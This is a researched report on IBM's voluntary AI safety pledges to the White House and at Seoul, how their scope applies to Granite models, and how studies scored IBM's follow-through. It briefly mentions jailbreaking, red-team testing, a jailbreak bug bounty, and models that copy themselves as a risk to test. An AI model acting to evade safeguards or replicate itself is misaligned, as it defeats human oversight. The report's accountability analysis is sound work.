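# IBM's voluntary AI safety commitments: the White House pledge of 2023 and the Seoul pledge of 2024

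## What did IBM promise in 2023 and 2024?

IBM has made two public promises to governments about the safety of its artificial intelligence. On 12 September 2023 it accepted eight commitments on safety, security and trust that the White House had first secured from seven other companies that July. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced with the names of 16 signatories. Both pledges are voluntary, so IBM faces no legal penalty for breaking them. What IBM must do to keep each pledge depends on the exact wording, especially on which models it covers.

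IBM sells AI to organisations, not to the general public. IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) lists its customers as governments and businesses in areas such as financial services, telecommunications and healthcare. IBM's own models, called Granite, include language, vision and speech models, as well as "guardian" models that look for risks in what users type and what a model answers. A trained model consists of weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. IBM publishes the weights of its main Granite models under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may download, adapt and use them. The newest generation of language models, Granite 4.2, dates from 25 August 2026, according to IBM's *Granite-4.2-8B* (2026). These models are small, with 3, 8 or 30 billion parameters (for practical purposes, weights), according to IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings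 native reasoning to enterprise agents*. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, about the earlier 4.0 generation, contrasts IBM's small models with the "trillion-parameter frontier models of rivals".

### The White House commitments, September 2023

IBM signed the White House pledge in September 2023, in the second of three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed in July. Adobe, Cohere, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed with IBM, and Apple signed alone in July 2024. Representatives of the eight September companies met Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House Chief of Staff Jeff Zients on the day of the announcement. Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023) quoted Adobe's general counsel, and FedScoop's *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks*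 quoted a Palantir executive, but neither quoted IBM.

The White House published the promises in two forms, a fact sheet for the public and a longer document with the detail. The fact sheet is worded more broadly. For example, it commits the companies to testing "their AI systems before their release", without limiting this to certain systems. The longer document, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), sets out the eight commitments as follows.

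1. Companies will red-team their models, which means testing them by deliberately trying to make them fail or cause harm. Both their own staff and independent experts will take part, for every major public release of a new model within the pledge's scope. The testers are to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, to cyberattacks, to the control of physical systems, to models that copy themselves, and to bias and discrimination. The companies also promise research on how AI systems reach their decisions and on making them harder to misuse.

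2. Companies will "work toward" sharing information about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The firm part of this promise is to set up or join a forum that develops common standards. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information on new threats, so a company could belong to one and still share little.

3. Unreleased weights will get the protection that a company gives its most valuable trade secrets. Only people whose job requires it will have access, a programme will look for insider threats, and staff will store and handle the weights in a secure environment. Since IBM publishes Granite weights, the promise protects them only until the day of release, along with any weights that IBM keeps to itself.

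4. Outsiders will have a reason to report flaws. Companies can offer bounties, contests or prizes for this, or can add their AI systems to a bug bounty that they already run, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws in a system.

5. Users will be able to tell when a company's system has made a piece of audio or visual content. Companies will develop watermarks or provenance data (a record of where a file came from), and tools with which people can check a file. The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Here too the fact sheet is broader: it refers to AI-generated "content" in general, while the commitment itself leaves out text, which is what a Granite language model produces.

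6. Each significant new public release within scope will come with a published report. It should cover the safety evaluations, the main limitations, the effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may hold back findings on dangerous capabilities that they could not responsibly disclose.

7. Research on the risks of AI to society will have priority, including work on bias and privacy. The supporting text adds general promises to empower trust and safety teams and to protect children.

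8. Companies will support the development of advanced AI for problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. They will also back the training of students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology.

The commitments range from specific duties to statements of good intent. Checking whether a company has a bug bounty is much easier than checking whether it has "empowered" a safety team. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) complain that the text as a whole gives no criteria that would settle whether a company has done enough.

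### Which models the White House pledge covers

Five of the eight commitments apply only to models or systems within the document's scope: those on red-teaming, protecting model weights, third-party reporting of flaws, marking AI-generated content and public reporting. A sentence near the top of the document defines that scope, and the White House changed the sentence between July and September 2023.

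The White House's July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limited its promises about particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. A briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), concluded that these promises would apply only to the next generation of models. The September text replaced the industry frontier with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment" as the point of comparison.

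The two wordings mean nearly the same thing for a company leading the field, but very different things for IBM. The 30-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.2, a new flagship model, is an example.

The July wording would cover Granite 4.2 only if it were more powerful overall than every model already on the market. IBM does not present it that way. Its product page compares Granite 4.2 with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is about the same size as Granite. Granite 4.2 would therefore fall outside the pledge, and IBM would not have to red-team it, offer a bounty or publish a report on it. A developer that always stayed slightly behind the leaders could keep releasing models indefinitely without any of the five commitments applying.

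Under the September wording, the version IBM accepted, the commitments cover a model if it is more powerful than IBM's own previous best. A new flagship normally meets that test, and IBM Research presents Granite 4.2 as an improvement in reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. If that makes it more powerful overall than the best earlier Granite, all five commitments apply, even if OpenAI's or Google's models are far ahead. It is less clear whether the smaller models in the release are covered, because the 3-billion-parameter version may well be weaker than the previous generation's strongest model. The two speech models released alongside them have 470 million parameters each and only transcribe speech, so they are almost certainly not covered.

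Even so, "current" could refer to the day a company signed or the day it releases a model. If it means the day of signing, the threshold stays at its 2023 level, and probably every recent Granite language model exceeds it. Even the July wording might then cover a good small model of 2026, which would only have to beat GPT-4 and its contemporaries. The White House also did not define "overall more powerful". Neither text specifies a benchmark, an amount of computing power or a person who decides, so in practice the company makes the judgement.

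The September version was wider in scope than July's, but some of its language was softer. Companies now promised to red-team and share information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The preamble also had a new sentence recognising that companies' responsibilities differ depending on their role in developing AI. These qualifications could matter a good deal to a supplier like IBM, which works for clients under contract and whose models serve particular business uses.

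### Legal force and duration

The White House pledge is not legally binding, as Axios reported on the day. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to tell the public about it. In July the administration called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, and it later described them as a "bridge to government action".

For that reason, the companies intend the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This wording specifies no date or country, so it is unclear whether a foreign law such as the European Union's AI Act could end an American company's promise to the White House.

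President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that the revocation did not undo the companies' promises. IBM had made its pledge to the Biden administration before the order was issued, and the pledge does not depend on the order, so by its own terms it remained in effect after that administration ended.

### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

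Eight months after the White House meeting, IBM signed the Seoul pledge, which was narrower in subject and more demanding. The other original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records the addition of more organisations on 7 February 2025.

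This time IBM did comment. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, said that "effective regulation coupled with corporate accountability" would let business and society benefit from AI. Two days later, according to Asia Business Daily's *IBM Vice President*, she told reporters in Seoul that governments should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself, since an algorithm for personal credit and one for restaurant recommendations are not fundamentally different. She also argued that openness makes AI safer because more people can examine a model and find its weaknesses. IBM had announced the open release of Granite models on 21 May, the day of the Seoul pledge. Her argument for regulating uses is in slight tension with the commitments IBM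 had just signed, which depend first on how capable a model is and only then on what people do with it.

The Seoul pledge covers only frontier AI. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the full text, defines this as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can do many different kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The text also restricts every mention of a model or system in the commitments to frontier AI.

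Before its numbered paragraphs, the Seoul pledge commits the signatories to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to show how they have done so by publishing a safety framework, a document on how a company assesses and limits severe risks. They had to publish it by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. IBM issued a statement on its AI governance on 7 February, a few days before the summit. All 16 signatories made this promise, and no paragraph deals with a signatory that has no frontier model. The text also does not list the severe risks. Eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes, then set out what the signatories will do and therefore what a framework has to explain.

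The first outcome, covered in paragraphs I to V, is that organisations identify, assess and manage risks effectively. Under paragraph I, companies will assess the risks of a frontier model before they deploy it and, as appropriate, before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, as appropriate, the results of tests by independent evaluators and governments.

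Paragraph II requires companies to set risk thresholds, the levels at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they had reduced it. For instance, a company might decide that a model crosses a threshold if it gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company must check whether a model has crossed its thresholds and monitor how close it is to doing so. It should define the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including its home government as appropriate (for IBM, the United States), explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations it would find intolerable. Companies can base thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed one.

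Under paragraph III, companies explain how they will find and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or improving security for unreleased weights. Under paragraph IV, each company sets out the process it intends to follow when a model reaches a threshold, and will continue to develop or deploy that model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing can bring the risk down far enough. Under paragraph V, they promise to keep investing in this work and to contribute to the science of assessing AI risk.

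The promise not to build or release a dangerous model is the strongest in either pledge, but it depends entirely on paragraph II. The company sets the threshold, measures its own model against it and judges the risk that remains. If a company never sets a threshold, the promise to stop never takes effect.

The second outcome is accountability. In its only paragraph, VI, companies promise to keep the commitments in paragraphs I to V by maintaining internal governance and assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources to the work.

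The third outcome is transparency to outsiders. In paragraph VII, companies promise to report publicly on how they carry out the first six paragraphs, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* singled out this exception as a limit on the pledge. Companies should still share the withheld information with trusted actors, such as their home governments, as appropriate. In paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models and their adherence to their own frameworks, so a company could comply by explaining that no outsiders take part.

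The Seoul pledge is also voluntary. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the pledge but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Unlike the White House document, the Seoul text sets no end point for the promises. It allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, if they tell the public and give their reasons.

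### What Seoul added and what it repeated

The Seoul text repeats all eight subjects of the 2023 White House list in the same order, in places almost word for word. The signatories affirm their commitment to these as "current best practices". The text omits the supporting detail, such as what a public report should contain and what protecting model weights involves. Its red-teaming commitment is also narrower, covering "severe and novel threats", while the White House document includes bias and discrimination.

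The Seoul pledge added commitments to publish a safety framework by February 2025, set risk thresholds, refrain from developing or deploying a model that exceeds them, assign responsibility internally, and report on how the company carries all this out. The framework is the easiest of these to check, because outsiders only need to see whether a suitable document existed by the deadline. The White House pledge included reports on individual models but no commitment to state in advance which risks would make a company stop developing or deploying a model.

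The change in scope may matter as much to IBM as any of the other changes. The White House pledge it accepted in September 2023 applied to new models that surpassed the company's own previous best. The Seoul pledge applies to models that at least match the most advanced ones from any developer, whereas the July 2023 text required a model to surpass them. A new Granite flagship can therefore fall within the White House pledge IBM accepted and outside the Seoul one. Whether any Granite model counts as frontier AI is disputed.

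## What has IBM published to show that it kept its promises?

IBM published its main account of the Seoul pledge on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. In this short statement, *Trustworthy AI at scale*, IBM offered "more details" on how its governance framework and company culture support responsible AI, and said that this "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". That is a weaker claim than having done everything in the pledge, and IBM did not explain what it had done about each of the Seoul text's eight paragraphs.

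Much of the statement is a list of projects and partnerships, several of them older than the pledge. In 2016, IBM co-founded the Partnership on AI, which develops guidelines for deploying models safely. It has offered free software tools for trustworthy AI since 2018, and in December 2023 it founded the AI Alliance with Meta to promote open AI. In 2024, IBM and 18 other enterprises worked with the Data & Trust Alliance to test standards for recording where data come from and what they are suitable for. This work is somewhat relevant to the Seoul promise to contribute to the science of assessing risk, but it does not show how IBM decides whether a particular Granite model is safe to release. On that subject, IBM refers readers to its earlier guide to using Granite responsibly.

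### The Responsible Use Guide

IBM's *Responsible Use Guide* dates from October 2024, and IBM (2024) linked to it when announcing the Granite 3.0 models on 21 October. The guide partly describes the company's own practice and partly advises businesses that build on open models. It doesn't mention the White House pledge or the Seoul pledge. It divides the work of making Granite safe into four steps.

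The first step, data preparation, deals mostly with copyright, privacy and offensive material. IBM records the source, owner, licence and geographic origin of each dataset. Before IBM can train on a dataset, a legal and governance review must clear its planned use, any restrictions and any personal information. IBM also excludes websites known for pirated material and filters out hate speech, profanity and malware. In a later article on how it built Granite, IBM said its researchers had avoided sites hosted outside the United States and the European Union, where they thought misleading content was harder to identify. They can also check new sources against a list of state-backed disinformation sites from the company NewsGuard.

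In the second step, training and alignment, IBM teaches the model how to respond to requests, including harmful ones. It first trains the model on examples of prompts with suitable answers. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which a second model, trained on human preferences, scores the answers. IBM generates many of the safety examples artificially from a smaller set of seed examples, which it sorts into seven categories:

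- malicious use, such as illegal or violent acts
- security and operational risks
- sensitive and personal information
- discrimination
- societal risks, such as disinformation and voter suppression
- conversations that touch on mental health, self-harm or harm to children
- undesirable requests that involve images or other media

By the time of the later article, IBM had about 80 written policies on sensitive topics. For each one, its researchers generated questions and answers that show the model when to help and when to decline.

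The third step is evaluation and screening for vulnerabilities. IBM runs a basic set of tests while a model is in training, then a broader set, and finally a complete one that covers harmfulness, robustness and privacy. People also prompt the finished model manually. For red-teaming, IBM gives selected employees access to Granite models, including unreleased versions, and volunteers from across the company look for weaknesses. An outside company, which IBM does not name, attacks the models with automated methods. The guide also lists three sets of test questions that IBM has published for anyone to use. The largest, SocialStigmaQA, has about 10,000 prompts and tests for bias related to 93 social stigmas.

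IBM describes these tests in some detail but reports no safety scores in the guide. The guide's only measurements of the models are of energy use, such as the estimated 640.6 megawatt-hours needed to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 3.0. IBM did publicise one safety result in its German announcement of Granite 3.0, reporting that the same model had beaten models from Meta and Mistral on every safety dimension of AttaQ. The result is weaker evidence because IBM wrote AttaQ itself. The test's 1,402 adversarial questions fall into seven classes, including deception, substance abuse and violence, but none deals specifically with weapons or cyberattacks. An appendix to the guide lists "dangerous use", such as making plans for weapons or malware, among many other risks, but the guide describes no test aimed at that risk in particular.

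IBM describes the fourth step, continuous feedback, in a single paragraph. It collects reports of problems, ranks them and uses them to improve the models, but a request for a new skill goes through the same process as a report of unsafe behaviour. IBM gives no figures for how many reports it receives or how quickly it acts on them.

### Granite Guardian

IBM accepts in the guide that some risk will remain after all four steps, and recommends that customers add their own layers of protection. Its main product for this is Granite Guardian, a family of models that check a user's prompt or another model's response and output "yes" if they detect a given risk and "no" if they do not. They work with any language model, including those of IBM's competitors.

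The first Guardian models had 2 or 8 billion parameters. IBM made each one by further training a Granite language model of the same size on human judgements and on artificial examples based on its red-teaming. The models check for social bias, hate, profanity, violence, sexual content, unethical behaviour and jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards). They also check for errors that matter to businesses, such as answers that the source documents do not support. Guardian has no separate category for weapons or cyberattacks either, although customers can describe an additional risk in a prompt and have Guardian check for it. For quick screening, IBM offers a model with 38 million parameters that detects only hate, abuse and profanity.

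IBM has published stronger results for Guardian than for the language models in the guide. According to IBM, Guardian models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, an independent comparison of such tools. When Granite and Guardian ran together, attacks from the HarmBench red-teaming test succeeded 0.03% of the time. But anyone who downloads Granite can run it without Guardian, and the 0.03% figure doesn't apply in that case.

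### Who can stop a release?

IBM's internal governance centres on its AI Ethics Board, which the company describes as a cross-disciplinary body that supports review and decision-making for its ethics policies, research, products and services. Kush Varshney, a senior IBM researcher who works on AI governance, is a member. Engineers, ethicists, lawyers and policy experts work on IBM's Granite models, and the company keeps records that trace each model back to its training data.

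The guide is much less clear about what happens when one of these people objects. IBM does not state when a new model must go before the Board, what standard the Board applies or whether it can block a release. The clearest veto in the guide is over data, because no dataset may be used in training without clearance. The February 2025 statement refers to "organizational governance structures" and "human oversight" but does not identify who makes the final decision. This gap is important because the Seoul promise not to release a dangerous model requires someone with the authority to refuse a release.

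### No counterpart for the White House pledge

Wang and colleagues name eight companies that released material explaining how they acted on the White House commitments or otherwise discussed their conduct: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The list includes Salesforce, which signed on the same day as IBM, but not IBM. It may not be exhaustive, but IBM's guide, its 2025 statement and the trust and safety page it had online in November 2026 do not mention the White House pledge.

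Such an account would not settle whether IBM had kept its word. Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of the claims they read. Salesforce, for instance, took credit for a bug bounty without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers preferred Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Such a page at least lets outsiders know which claims to check. For IBM, they have to search product pages, technical papers and announcements, and work out which promise each item might fulfil.

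### Audits, bounties and signed models

IBM added several safeguards around the launch of Granite 4.0 in autumn 2025, about two years after signing the White House pledge. ITdaily's *IBM Launches Granite 4.0* reported three: certification to an international standard, a bug bounty and signed model files.

The standard, ISO 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies and safeguards. IBM had its certificate by 15 October 2025, when Nemko Digital published *IBM Granite 4.0*. According to Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, the certificate applies to the management system for Granite's language models, so it does not cover the vision and speech models. IBM disclosed that the auditor, Schellman, had direct access to the training data. The disclosure appears in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, a set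 of answers about Granite that Stanford researchers collected and scored.

IBM employees describe the result in slightly different ways. Gauthier and Leist report "zero non-conformities", meaning the auditor found no departures from the standard. Le Hors and Leist, in *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework*, report zero *major* non-conformities, which would allow for minor ones. Either way, the audit is good evidence that IBM has an organised process for managing its language models, but it did not test how those models behave.

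The bug bounty comes closer to such a test. IBM offered up to $100,000 in total, through the security company HackerOne, to researchers who could jailbreak Granite. Only invited researchers could take part at the start, and they had to attack Granite with Guardian switched on. IBM reasoned that businesses should be using the two together, so it would learn little from an attack that Guardian already stops. That makes sense for IBM's customers, but it leaves out people who run Granite alone. IBM planned to turn successful attacks into new training data. The bounty is unusual for IBM, which says in its general policy for reporting security flaws that it "does not participate in a bug bounty awards program", though individual teams may occasionally make exceptions.

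IBM attaches a cryptographic signature to each Granite model, which users can check to confirm that the file came from IBM and that nobody has altered it since. This protects customers against tampered copies, but it has little to do with the White House promise to guard unreleased weights. IBM's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* also announced that the company had released information about the Granite 4.0 models and their datasets in a machine-readable format, so businesses can automatically check whether a model meets their internal safety policies.

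IBM has continued this work in 2026. Its *Granite trust, safety and security*, as it stood in late November, describes red-teaming both with single prompts and with longer conversations in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies. IBM runs these attacks with ARES, its open-source tool. The latest Guardian, version 4.1, also checks the workflows of AI agents. IBM still calls model signing experimental, but it has posted instructions for verifying Granite 5.0 models. It also claims that its language models outperform similar ones on "core safety benchmarks", but doesn't give the scores on that page.

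### Later codes and pledges

IBM has since signed one further set of commitments, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that IBM was among the first 26 companies to sign. Signing is voluntary, but unlike the White House and Seoul pledges, the code is tied to a law. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which applies to them whether or not they sign.

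The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists IBM as a signatory without restriction, whereas xAI signed only the safety chapter. IBM has therefore accepted all three. The first two chapters apply to every provider of general-purpose models and involve documenting each model and having a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those that the AI Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

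Granite probably falls below that level. The act presumes systemic risk when a model's training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. In the answers that Stanford CRFM published, IBM reported 5.66 × 10^23 operations for the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.0, about one-eighteenth of the threshold. The largest Granite 4.0 model has about 30 billion parameters, and ITdaily reports that this generation was trained on 22 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for each token, its training would have taken roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. The safety chapter IBM agreed to may therefore not apply to any model it makes, unless the Commission uses its power to classify a smaller model as a systemic risk.

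IBM did not sign the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a new promise that AI companies made to the White House in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to stronger internal controls and independent audits. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that the administration has since given them until 31 December 2026 to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place, and until 31 January 2027 to have controls and independent review committees.

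It is less certain whether IBM supports the Dumfries House Principles, ten broad principles for human-centred AI that came out of a meeting called by King Charles III. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), published on 4 December, names participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon "and other major technology companies". LaCasse gives a similarly incomplete list of signatories. IBM is on neither list, but it could be one of the unnamed companies.

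## How much evidence is there that IBM kept the White House commitments?

By the end of 2024, IBM had published enough to show that it was meeting about half of the specific promises in the White House pledge. There was good evidence on public reporting but none on red-teaming, model weight security or bounties. Wang and colleagues reported these results in the first comprehensive assessment of how all 16 signatories had acted on the pledge.

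### How the researchers scored the companies

The pledge has no test of whether a company has done enough, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledge's own wording. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four indicators, on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and the protection of children. To earn the point for "empowering" a trust and safety team, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had enough resources and authority.

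The researchers counted only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, which ruled out leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They collected documents by hand and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for others. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship, which for IBM was Granite 3.0. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). All four researchers settled the rest by discussion. They attributed much of the disagreement to the pledge's ambiguous wording, so another team could reasonably have given IBM a few points more or fewer.

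A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting requires companies to publish what they have done, so a company could guard its model weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. A point also does not show that the pledge made any difference, because the company might have done the same thing without it.

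### IBM's score

| Commitment | Points | Share | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | 0% | IBM tests its models but disclosed too little about the tests |
| Information sharing | 2 of 4 | 50% | IBM belongs to two relevant groups; no evidence that it shares sensitive information on risks through a restricted forum or with government |
| Model weight security | 0 of 3 | 0% | No clear statement that IBM applies its security practices to Granite |
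| Third-party reporting | 0 of 2 | 0% | No bounty found |
| Watermarking | 4 of 4 | 100% | Default points, because IBM's flagship models do not generate audio or images |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | 86% | Good documentation of Granite 3.0, but no results on the most severe risks |
| Societal-risk research | 2 of 4 | 50% | Research on safety and privacy; no evidence on child protection or an empowered trust and safety team |
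| Society's challenges | 2 of 3 | 67% | $30 million of technology and services for water management, and AI training for two million people; no programme to help citizens understand AI |
| **Total** | **16 of 30** | **53.3%** | |

IBM's 53.3% equals the average for all 16 companies, which together earned 256 of 480 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. IBM came seventh, behind the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced models. It scored highest of the eight companies that signed in September 2023, just ahead of Nvidia and Salesforce, which each scored 50%.

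The total gives most weight to the commitments with the most indicators. Public reporting, where IBM scored highest after watermarking, has seven indicators, while third-party reporting has two. If the eight commitments count equally, IBM's score is (0 + 50 + 0 + 0 + 100 + 86 + 50 + 67) ÷ 8, or 44%, below the 49% average for all companies on the same measure.

The watermarking points also inflate IBM's score, because IBM earned them for making no audio or image generators. Excluding watermarking, IBM has 12 of 26 points, or 46%. But many other companies benefited in the same way, and the average without watermarking is 47%, so IBM still looks typical.

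IBM's point for sharing information with other companies seems generous. To earn it, a signatory had to share non-public information, mainly for safety. The only evidence Wang and colleagues give for IBM is its membership of the AI Alliance. Salesforce earned the point in the same way. Inflection's involvement with the Partnership on AI did not earn the point, because the researchers saw no sign of private information-sharing there. They cite no such sign for the AI Alliance either. Without this point, IBM would have 15 of 30, the same as Nvidia.

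The paper's scores for some other companies are inconsistent. The text gives both Palantir and Scale AI 36.7%, but the tables give Palantir 47% and Scale AI 40%. The text also lists Palantir among 11 companies that got no points for weight security, but the tables give it full points by default because it is not known to develop frontier models. This is why the paper reports the average for weight security as both 17% and 23%. The overall average of 53.3% matches the tables, and IBM's scores are the same throughout.

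### Why IBM scored zero for red-teaming

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that IBM red-teamed Granite. They noted the company's volunteers, its outside testing firm and the many risk evaluations in the Granite 3.0 technical report, but found that none of this met their criteria.

Internal red-teaming had to cover misuse, societal risks and national security, but the researchers found no evidence that IBM's volunteers covered them. For external red-teaming, a company had to describe what the outside experts did, and IBM had not. Only Anthropic and OpenAI met the remaining indicator, which required tests for every danger listed in the pledge, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves.

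IBM still earned a point under public reporting for its adversarial test results, because the technical report includes red-teaming results. A company could earn that point by publishing any results that bear on whether a model is fit for release, whichever dangers the tests covered. Amazon, Google and Meta had the opposite outcome, earning points for internal red-teaming but none for reporting adversarial tests, because they described their methods without publishing the results.

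IBM missed only one public-reporting point, the one for safety evaluations. It had published some evaluations, but the criterion required tests of severe risks, and the technical report had no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The lack of published evidence on severe risks contributed to three of IBM's 14 zeros, those for internal red-teaming, coverage of the listed risks, and safety evaluations.

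These criteria may be stricter than the promise IBM made. Under the September 2023 text, companies committed to attend to the listed dangers only where they were relevant to the model, but the criterion for covering them has no such exception. IBM could argue that a small 2024 model made for business use would be of little use to someone building a weapon. That may well be true, but to judge it, outsiders would need to see a test, or at least a published explanation of why IBM thought one unnecessary.

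### What weight security means for a company that publishes its weights

IBM sells security services to clients, but it scored zero on all three weight-security indicators because it did not clearly disclose that it used the same practices when training Granite.

By the researchers' cut-off date, anyone could download the model they were scoring. The promise covers only unreleased weights, so it applies to a Granite model from the start of training until release, and to any version IBM never publishes.

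This protection has some value. It could, for example, stop a thief from taking a version that has not yet had its safety training. But a leak would matter much less than at a company like OpenAI, which keeps the weights of its flagship models secret. If Granite leaked a month before its release, most people would just get the model a month early.

Wang and colleagues gave default points to companies without audio or image generators, and to Palantir for weight security, but not to IBM or Meta for publishing their weights. That is defensible because the promise to protect weights still applies before release, but the zeros are weak evidence of a safety problem at IBM. Without watermarking and weight security, IBM has 12 of 23 points, or 52%. The researchers also criticise the pledge for making nearly the same demands of companies with very different roles, and recommend tailoring future commitments.

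### Which zeros IBM's later steps would change

IBM's 2025 bug bounty would probably earn the point for establishing a bounty. It was open only to invited researchers at first, but Anthropic and Inflection earned the point with similarly restricted schemes. IBM would not earn the second point, for adding AI systems to an existing bounty programme, because it has no general programme. The pledge requires companies to do only one of the two, so a company can keep this commitment in full and still score only one point out of two.

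IBM has also disclosed more about how it protects model weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave it credit for describing how it prevents the theft or unauthorised release of weights. This would probably raise at least one of IBM's three zeros for weight security, depending on the measures described. One extra point for the bounty and one for weight security would bring IBM's total to 18 of 30, or 60%.

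The red-teaming zeros are less likely to change. IBM now explains more about its methods, but it would also need to show that it tests for weapons and the other listed dangers. The international certificate and signed model files do not directly match any of the 30 indicators. IBM's later steps do little about the zeros for child protection and an empowered trust and safety team. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

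### IBM's record score for transparency

IBM does much better in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual Stanford-based project that scores the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. In the 2025 edition IBM scored 95 out of 100, against an average of about 41. Writer, another company that sells AI to businesses, came second with 72, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. IBM's score was the highest in the index's three editions, up from 64 in 2024.

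The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover what happens after release. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of them, including IBM, wrote their own reports on a flagship model, in IBM's case Granite 3.3. The researchers compiled reports for the other six companies from public information. Two team members scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then saw their initial scores and could correct or add to their answers, after which the average score rose by almost 10 points.

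This method rewards companies that make an effort, because a company writing its own report could publish new information to earn a point, whereas Wang and colleagues used only what was already public. Reports written by companies scored about twice as high as those compiled by the researchers, though this may be partly because less open companies were less willing to write one. IBM prepared carefully, and nearly all its answers followed the format of the examples the researchers supplied.

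The index is not a fully independent check on the earlier study, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both. The Stanford centre that runs the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose the partnerships and state that they did not affect the scoring. Google scored only 41, so a partnership does not guarantee a high score.

IBM met six indicators that no other company met, including disclosing its sources of licensed data, releasing code that others can use to train and run the model, and letting outsiders reproduce its risk evaluation.

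### What IBM disclosed about risks and mitigations

IBM earned all five points on risks, while the average company earned about a third. IBM listed the risks it had considered, published the results of tests run before release, and disclosed which outside parties had evaluated the model. It also released the code and prompts for its risk tests, which is particularly useful because other researchers can repeat the tests and check the results.

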